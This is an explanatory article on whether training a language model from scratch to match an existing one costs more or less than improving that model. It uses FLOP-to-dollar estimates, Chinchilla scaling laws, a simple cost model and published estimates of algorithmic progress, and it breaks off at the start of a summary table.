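# The cost of training an AI model from scratch to match an existing one, compared with the cost of improving that model

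## What does it mean to match a model from scratch, or to improve on it?

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, usually for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, until it performs well. The computing alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the most capable models, and a developer who wants a better model has to pay for more computing.

Suppose a developer has trained a large model with 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI training, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about five times as many. A second developer wants to train an equally good model from scratch, while the first wants to improve the one it has. Which of them has to spend more?

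Either task could plausibly cost more. A developer starting from scratch has to repeat work that others have already done, but is aiming for a level of performance known to be reachable. A developer that already has the model starts far ahead, but has to surpass that level.

Forecasters ask how these costs compare because AI systems may come to do AI research themselves. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether retraining every generation from scratch would slow the resulting feedback loop. Analysts of competition want to know how much it costs a follower to catch up with a leader. Regulators need to distinguish adapting a model from making a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the original training compute. This test applies only to developers other than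 the original one, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

What a language model can do depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. A new model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Each training step feeds the model a new batch of data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training from it without repeating the earlier training.

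Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then uses smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as good answers to hard questions, ratings by people, and tasks whose results a program can check. In one form of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did. Post-training used to be a cheap finishing step, but at some companies it is no longer cheap. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

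The holder in the example can therefore improve on the model by doing more post-training on the existing checkpoint, continuing its pre-training on new data, or training a larger network from random weights.

### From FLOP to dollars

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders calculate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

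cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the chip that does most of this work. Its peak is the speed on the specification sheet, which is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 and H100 when they calculate with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip sustains in practice, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, the model in the example would take 112 million GPU-hours and cost about $225 million. The lowest-cost combination in their ranges (35% and $1.50) gives $120 million, and the highest (15% and $3.00) gives $560 million.

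Grok 4 looks cheaper per operation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which cost about $490 million at $1.90–2.20 an hour. A separate calculation from the price of owned chips and electricity gives the same total. Over 5×10^26 FLOP, that is roughly $100 million per 10^26. But these estimates imply that the chips sustained 57% of their 16-bit peak, far above what Denain and Wu assume. Denain and Wu deliberately set their range low because the H800 has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth than the H100. xAI may also have run some of the arithmetic at lower precision, where peak speeds are higher. Or one of the estimates may be off, since Epoch warns that both the FLOP and the hours rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Outsiders can't narrow the price of a 10^26 FLOP run much further than $100 million to $500 million.

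For some closed models, even the FLOP figure is too uncertain to use for a cost estimate. Epoch AI instead estimated the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the chips used, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though the extremes are unlikely to occur together.

Prices also change over time. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite rent of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices in the same table rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 the following April. Prices also vary on a given day. In mid-October 2026, actual transactions were at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions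 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Cost also depends on whether the developer rents or owns its hardware. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of up to 45 models both ways, and the rental estimates were about twice as high on average as those for owned hardware and energy. For a handful of models they also included staff pay, which made up 29–49% of the development cost and isn't captured by a FLOP count.

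FLOP is therefore a cleaner unit than dollars for comparing two developers. If both buy compute at the same date and use it in the same way, the price per FLOP cancels out. It cancels less well if one of them relies more on RL, because a model in RL spends much of its time generating attempts, which keeps chip utilisation low. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for RL in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. Taking the middle of each range, a FLOP of RL costs between 2 and 4.5 times as much as a FLOP of pre-training, so an improvement that looks tiny in FLOP may look considerably larger in dollars.

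### When is one model as good as another?

Using compute to judge whether one model matches another would be circular here, because the question is how much compute a given capability takes. Compute would otherwise be the simplest measure. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability and gives this as one reason why regulators write thresholds in FLOP.

During pre-training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Theorists like loss because it falls smoothly as training goes on, but it is a poor way to compare two developers' products. Losses are not comparable between models that learned from different data or that split text into different pieces, and post-training can make a model much more useful without lowering its loss.

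A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, avoids this problem but can only distinguish between models over a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and that very good and even better ones both score 100%. A new model that scores 100% on an old test may have matched the existing model, or may still be far behind it.

Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's overview, into a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The fit gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses them so that the expected scores come close to the real ones:

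expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The same improvement would therefore look much larger to someone who had only the ARC-AGI scores than to someone who had only the WeirdML scores.

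Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release date, so one can plot it against compute without circular reasoning. But some compute figures are themselves estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, for example, but it imputed this low-precision estimate from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure is not evidence of how much compute those scores require.

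The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI released the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to them, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, do so more aggressively. That would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the six included the two at the top of the index, Fable 5.2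 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Two costs and five choices

The match cost of a model is what it costs, at a given date, to train another model from random weights to the same capability. The advance cost is what it costs the holder of an existing model to reach a stated higher capability, whether or not they build on the old weights. Neither cost has a definite value, and the two can't be compared, until five things are settled.

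The most obvious factor is the size of the improvement, which can range from a point or two on the index to a whole new generation. Suppose, generously, that all the training in the existing 10^26 FLOP model carries over to its successor. If the successor would take 1.2×10^26 FLOP from scratch, the holder needs another 0.2×10^26, a fifth of the compute required to match the existing model. If it would take 5×10^26, the holder needs another 4×10^26, four times the compute required to match. A fivefold increase is not unusual, since Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by about that much per year since 2020.

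Both costs should also be estimated for the same date. As methods improve, a given capability takes fewer FLOP, so a newcomer who starts next year won't pay what the original developer paid. Press comparisons often ignore this. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive AI spending* compares the cost of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training had cost more than $100 million. Part of that gap comes from two years of progress, which would have lowered costs for an American company too.

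The comparison also depends on what is counted. Denain and Wu define the final training run as the compute used to train the released model, including both pre-training and post-training, and find that it makes up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies they studied. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a newcomer who already knows can save far more than a comparison of final runs would suggest. Company accounts are not detailed enough to show how spending divides between the two for any single model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's stock-market filing that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

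Training "from scratch" means that the newcomer starts with random weights, but the term doesn't specify what else the newcomer has. That might be almost nothing, or it might be all the field's published research. A newcomer who can query the existing model can also train on its answers, which is called distillation. One who can get the model's weights can match it without any training. For example, R1 is an open-weight model, and users of the platform Hugging Face had downloaded it over ten million times when ITPro wrote about it. The definition of match cost excludes copying the weights, because it requires random starting weights, but it includes the other cases.

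The last choice is whether to count money already spent on the existing model. For DeepSeek's R1, this alone determines whether matching or improving costs more. According to figures in ITPro, DeepSeek spent around $6 million on the base model and then $294,000 on the training that turned it into R1. A newcomer using the same methods at the same date would have paid about $6 million to match the base model, while DeepSeek paid about a twentieth of that to improve it. If DeepSeek's earlier spending is included, improving the model cost about $6.3 million, slightly more than matching it.

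Advance cost, as defined here, excludes past spending because no future decision by the holder can recover it. The total cost of a capability includes that spending. The European Commission similarly counts past compute in its other compute test, which presumes systemic risk once a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

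## What do scaling laws say about the price of the next step?

Whether improving a model costs more than matching it depends largely on the size of the improvement. Researchers can estimate the cost of improvements of different sizes using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. They use these formulas to predict how far the loss will fall if a developer makes a model larger or trains it on more text.

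### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. When they chose the model size well for each budget, the loss fell with training compute C as

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

This is a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, however much compute the developer has already used.

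The same paper gives a simple way to count compute. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore uses

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan's law can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually bring the loss down to zero. Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

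L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect model would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. More compute can shrink the last two terms but not E, so their sum is called the reducible loss. After training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, the researchers estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

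The two papers recommend different ways of spending a larger budget. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommends a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's team recommends increasing each a little more than threefold. Hoffmann's team attributes much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it during a run on a preset schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

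Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new way of dividing compute between parameters and tokens was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute.

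### What a lower loss costs

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose N and D so that 6ND equals C. Making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the size term by α%, and the second raises the data term by β%. The developer has found the best size when these two effects cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into the loss formula gives

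reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published α and β, the exponent is −0.154. Cutting the reducible loss by 10% then takes about 2 times the compute (0.9^(−1/0.154)), and halving it takes about 90 times.

Those published values turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their refit is

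L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes for the difference. The program that searched for the best-fitting values had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The refit is more believable because it agrees with the original paper's two other methods. Hoffmann's formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the other methods and the refit all give about 20, which is what his team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) checked another possible source of error, the model sizes. Three sets of figures for those sizes differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice between them hardly changes the results.

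The correction makes large improvements considerably cheaper:

| Cut in reducible loss | Compute needed, published exponents | Compute needed, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 50% | 91 times | 49 times |

Even the refit leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If both exponents are off by one standard error in the same direction, halving the reducible loss takes from 40 to 60 times the compute. The compute needed for a 10% cut barely changes.

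Extrapolation to today's models adds more uncertainty. For the 10^26 FLOP model in the previous section, the refit gives a best size of about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.88, of which only 0.063 is reducible. But the standard error on E alone is 0.03, so the formula can't give a precise estimate of how much loss is left to remove. Chinchilla, the largest run that Hoffmann's team used as a check, had less than 1% of this compute. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on several collections of runs, and the formula's errors are roughly three to seven times larger for distant extrapolation than within the fitted range. The formula is therefore more reliable for estimating the relative price of a modest step than for predicting where the frontier will be after several large ones.

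### A model of the two costs

Let C now stand for the match cost of an existing model in FLOP. With the same methods, training a better model from scratch would take r times as much, or rC. I call r the step ratio in what follows only as shorthand for the size of the improvement in compute. The holder of the existing model saves some of that expense by reusing what it has. If the saving is a fraction φ of the match cost, then

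advance cost = rC − φC = (r − φ)C

Matching costs C, so it is the more expensive of the two only if r is less than 1 + φ.

The inherited fraction φ can't be below 0, because a holder who gains nothing from the old weights can ignore them and start again. It also can't be above 1, as long as the newcomer's copy would be an equally good starting point. If φ were above 1, anyone could train the better model for less than rC by first matching the existing model and then improving it, so rC would not be the from-scratch cost.

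| Step ratio r | Advance cost if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.5 | If φ = 1 | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3C | 0.8C | 0.3C | 77% |
| 2 | 2C | 1.5C | C | 50% |
| 3 | 3C | 2.5C | 2C | 33% |
| 10 | 10C | 9.5C | 9C | 10% |

Improving is cheaper than matching in only two of these twelve cases, both with r = 1.3. At r = 2, the two cost the same if the holder inherits everything. Above r = 2, improving costs more no matter how well the holder reuses the old model.

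Under the scaling laws, doubling compute cuts reducible loss by 10% with the published exponents and by 12% with the refit. A larger improvement always costs more than matching the existing model from scratch, provided that the model's holder achieves the improvement through pre-training and uses the same methods as the newcomer.

The last column shows how quickly the benefit of reusing the old weights shrinks as r grows. The holder can save at most C out of a total of rC, or 1/r of it. Reusing the weights well can therefore save most of the compute for a small update, but even perfect reuse saves only a tenth when the new model needs ten times the compute of the old one.

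A whole generation falls in the second group. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Methods improve over the year as well, which implies an r of at least 5 for a year's progress. Spending has grown more slowly. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023. But a dollar buys more computing each year, which helps both developers equally. With r = 5, the advance cost is between 4C and 5C.

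Better training methods lower both costs, but they change the ratio between them only if they cut compute by a larger proportion at one level than at the other. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed at both levels to a quarter. Matching then costs 0.25C. With r = 3 and φ = 0.5, improving costs 0.625C instead of 2.5C, which is still 2.5 times the cost of matching. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that some important gains grow with scale, which would lower r.

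### Why continuing a finished run gives less for the money

The obvious way to inherit everything is to load the last checkpoint and keep training. If this worked perfectly, φ would be 1, but the model's number of parameters is already fixed. A developer who continues the old run can therefore use more compute only to train on more data, while one who starts again can split it between a larger model and more data.

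Suppose the existing model had the best size for its budget. Under the refit, 51% of its reducible loss comes from the size term and 49% from the data term. The holder now trains it on ten times as many tokens in total, which brings total compute to 10C. The size term stays at 51% of the original reducible loss, while the data term is multiplied by 10^(−0.3658), which reduces it from 49% to 21%. Reducible loss therefore falls to 72% of its original value.

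A fresh run with 10C would do better, training a model 3.3 times as large on 3.1 times as many tokens and lowering reducible loss to 66%. A fresh run needs only 6.2C to reach 72%. The holder used 9C on top of the original C, so it would have saved money by discarding the checkpoint and starting over. With the published exponents, the fresh run needs 7.1C, which is still less than 9C.

For smaller extensions the checkpoint is well worth keeping:

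| Total tokens, compared with the original run | New compute if the holder continues | Compute from scratch for the same loss | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | C | 1.9C | 0.91 |
| 3 times | 2C | 2.7C | 0.68 |
| 5 times | 4C | 3.9C | 0 |
| 10 times | 9C | 6.2C | 0 |

The implied φ is the difference between the third column and the second, or 0 where starting again takes less compute. The two options need the same compute when the new training uses about 3.9 times the original compute, or 4.7 times with the published exponents. Below that point the penalty is mild because a model can be somewhat larger or smaller than the best size without needing much more compute. Using their own equations, Kaplan and colleagues had also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach a given loss.

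The formula gives these values of φ for an ideal case, and experiments on real checkpoints may give lower ones, partly because of the learning-rate schedule. By the end of a run like Chinchilla's, the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak. The holder can continue training in very small steps, or raise the rate again and disturb what the model has learned. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly worsens the result, so a developer can't plan a very long run and stop at any point without harming the model. They concluded that developers should fix both the model size and the training length before they begin.

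The data may also run out. Ten times the tokens of the 10^26 FLOP example is 160 trillion. If the holder had to repeat text to reach that total, the formula would no longer apply, because Hoffmann's team fitted it to runs that stopped before completing one pass through their dataset.

Many developers have already used up part of the benefit of continuing. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more data so that it will be cheap to use. Suppose a model has already had five times the best number of tokens for its size, and its holder doubles that number. By the refit, the smallest from-scratch run that matches the existing model takes 3.9C. Training the better model from scratch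 takes 6.2C, while continuing takes 5C, so the holder saves 1.2C and φ is only about 0.3. For the same proportional improvement, a model that started at the best ratio would have a φ of about 0.97.

An oversized model, by contrast, has more to gain from additional data. Gopher was trained on only about one token per parameter, so more data would have helped it a great deal. Developers who expect to improve a model later could deliberately make it too large at first, but they would pay more to run it in the meantime.

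### Does a lower loss make a more capable model?

The prices above are for lowering a model's loss, but buyers care about how well it performs tasks. These prices overstate the cost of improvement if a small fall in loss raises benchmark scores steeply, and understate it if scores hardly move. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

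Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a rough idea of how lower loss translates into benchmark scores. In the refit, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 14% lower than Gopher's, about what a developer would get from 2.3 times the compute in a well-proportioned run. Its total loss is only a little more than 1% lower, but any user would notice the gains that came with it. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. This is only one pair of models, and they differed in some details of their training.

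Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter held constant, accuracy Q followed

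−log Q = A/C^α

A and α here differ by benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is the score corrected for guessing. The formula implies that if multiplying compute by some factor raises Q from 50% to 71%, multiplying it by the same factor again raises Q to 84%, and a third time to 92%.

The researchers fitted this law to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2 percentage points and was largest, at 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. A factor of 6.7 covers most steps that a holder would consider, so this result is encouraging for estimating r in terms of benchmark scores. But the largest of these runs used about 4×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example. The researchers also left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so the law describes tasks that a model can already do to some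 extent. It can't be used to predict when a model will begin to succeed at a task that it currently fails.

They also fitted a version with separate terms for size and data, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, which has the same form as Hoffmann's formula without E. Its average relative error on held-out runs was 6.4%. The fixed-size penalty therefore applies to accuracy as well. The size term keeps the score below 100% however much data the holder adds.

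Other researchers are much less optimistic. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines models from two earlier projects and concludes that in most cases no predictable law links loss to benchmark performance. Some scores jump suddenly, some get worse before they get better, and some show no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), citing Lourie and colleagues, reports that as few as 39% of tasks may scale reliably. However, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors in predicting accuracy on 14 popular benchmarks from several validation losses (losses on text kept out of training).

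Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks each group chose and how it scored them. The training data matters too. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even when the model's size or architecture changes. This suggests that loss is a reasonable guide to r for a single developer with one dataset.

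Combining many benchmarks avoids some of the irregularity of single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one scale using the method behind the ECI. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress on this scale was steady while compute grew exponentially, as one would expect if multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability.

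If a year's gain of 0.55 units takes at least the fivefold increase in compute that Epoch AI estimates, then doubling compute adds at most about 0.24 units, or roughly six or seven points on the ECI. The step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 was 0.14 units, small enough that improving could have been cheaper than matching, but the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 units, far too large for that. This conversion is crude because it assumes that compute raises capability at the same rate in pre-training and post-training.

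The cost model doesn't depend on the loss, since r can refer to any measure of capability. But unpredictable scores make r hard to know in advance. This is mostly a problem for the holder, since the newcomer knows that its target is within reach. If the holder budgets for r = 1.5 and the target needs r = 3, its bill rises from 0.5C to 2C, even if it inherits everything.

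## How fast does the cost of matching a fixed capability fall?

Scaling laws give the price of a better model on the assumption that methods stay the same. In practice, better network designs, training procedures and datasets keep lowering the match cost. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then

match cost after t years = C ÷ g^t

Serious estimates of the catch-up rate g include both 3 and 20, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone choosing between leading and following. Suppose the holder of a model spends 0.3C today on a small improvement, with r = 1.3 and everything inherited. A newcomer can match the original model for the same 0.3C after waiting 13 months if g is 3, or less than five months if g is 20.

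### Catching up and moving the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the leading developers for the compute they have. It is much harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well an old method would do with as much compute as modern models use, and hardly anyone trains models that way. The usual workaround is to train small models with the old method and extrapolate with a scaling law.

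Effective compute puts both sources of improvement into one number:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain over a reference method

If a new method needs a third of the compute an older one did to reach the same capability, a 10^26 FLOP run with the new method has an effective compute of 3×10^26 FLOP relative to the older method. If methods improve this much every year and developers also use five times as many FLOP each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

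The cost of matching an existing model probably falls faster than the cost of improving on the best one. A follower knows that the target is within reach, may have read how the leader got there, and can often train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Distillation doesn't help the leader much. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, a developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train can distil it into a cheaper one, but distillation won't turn another 10^25 FLOP into a better model.

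### Estimates from released models

In an early measurement from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The usual estimate for language models has been that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold fall over the period.

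This figure is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, and after a data update its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI describes a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

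Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate with the scale on which they had placed 179 models. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To separate the two, the researchers compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share methods and data and differ mainly in how much compute they used, so the slope across them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Using that value, they calculated b for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

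Only twelve models determine k, and g is very sensitive to it. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives a g of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives a g of 20. A lower k raises g because the less compute appears to contribute, the more of the observed progress has to come from better methods. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals for g range from 1 to 50. Following the developers with the most efficient methods, rather than those with the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20, with an interval of 7 to 40, but compute and methods improved together over these years, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

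These numbers also give a better estimate of the step ratio r. Doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units of capability, half the earlier upper limit of 0.24. The 0.14-unit step from o3 to GPT-5 then gives an r of 2.3. Using each Llama generation's k instead gives values of r between 2.0 and 3.2. If OpenAI had made the improvement through pre-training, even this small step would probably have been at or beyond the point where improving a model costs more than matching it.

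A year of frontier progress (0.55 units) would take 26 times the compute if methods stayed the same. Better methods reduce that to a little over 4 times, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI observes. When r is 26, reusing the old weights saves at most 4%.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The highest estimates come from a simpler method that needs no statistical model of how compute produces capability. Researchers pick a capability level, find the cheapest model that had reached it by each date, and measure how quickly that lowest cost falls.

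Epoch AI includes a 2025 estimate of this kind by Scher, who used models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For capability, Scher took the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one score. At each threshold (5 points, 10 points, 15 points and so on), the procedure was as follows:

1. List all the models that score at least that much, in order of release.
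2. Keep the first model, and after it only those that used less training compute than every earlier one.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release date.

The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up at that threshold. The median across thresholds was 16 times a year, and a mean weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most was nearly 60 times a year. After considering other evidence, Scher's own estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

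For example, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, an eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given capability would fall 46-fold in a year.

However, the individual lines give very different rates. At a score of 50 the requirement fell by a factor of 2 a year, and at 45 by a factor of 30,000. Each line rests on between two and eight models, so one unusual model can change it completely. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated compute of roughly a tenth as much. The field as a whole did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth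 of the compute, which would imply an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, a year. They tried the same line-fitting method on their own scale, got results from 2 to 400 with a median of 10, and considered it less reliable than their main approach.

One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both seemed to have used a lot of compute for their ability, accounted for most of Scher's result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Errors in the compute estimates can still distort the result, because the method keeps only the models that used the least compute for their ability. A model whose compute is underestimated can therefore set the trend, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. An early version of the analysis gave 200 times a year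 because of a couple of wrong database entries.

The lines for low scores start too high and fall too steeply because they begin with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker and cheaper models had very likely passed 5 already, but the data lack either a score or a compute estimate for them.

Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, a difference that could be chance. If tuning caused all of it, it would equal about a factor of 2 in compute. That would matter to an estimate of 3 times a year, but it wouldn't bring an estimate of 16 times a year down to 3.

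The objection most relevant to costs is about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They score higher for the same training compute but cost more to run. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model was a reasoning model. Running it through the whole index cost about $38 at one provider's prices, compared with about $3.40 for the older model. Without the reasoning, the two base models performed about equally well. Scher treats reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress and argues that the cost of running a model on any one task is usually small. That is fair when judging whether someone can obtain a capability at all. But a company that intends to serve millions of users has to consider the costs of both training and running the model, so g overstates its saving.

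Scher and the critic both forecast how much compute it would take to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within a year of its release. The model came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3×10^23, about a thirteenth, with an 80% interval from 6×10^22 to 10^24. They disagreed much less about the next year than about the method. The date has passed, but current scores can't settle the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. Testing them would require scoring this year's small models on the 2025 version and estimating their training compute.

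The estimates for language models compare as follows:

| Method and data | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|
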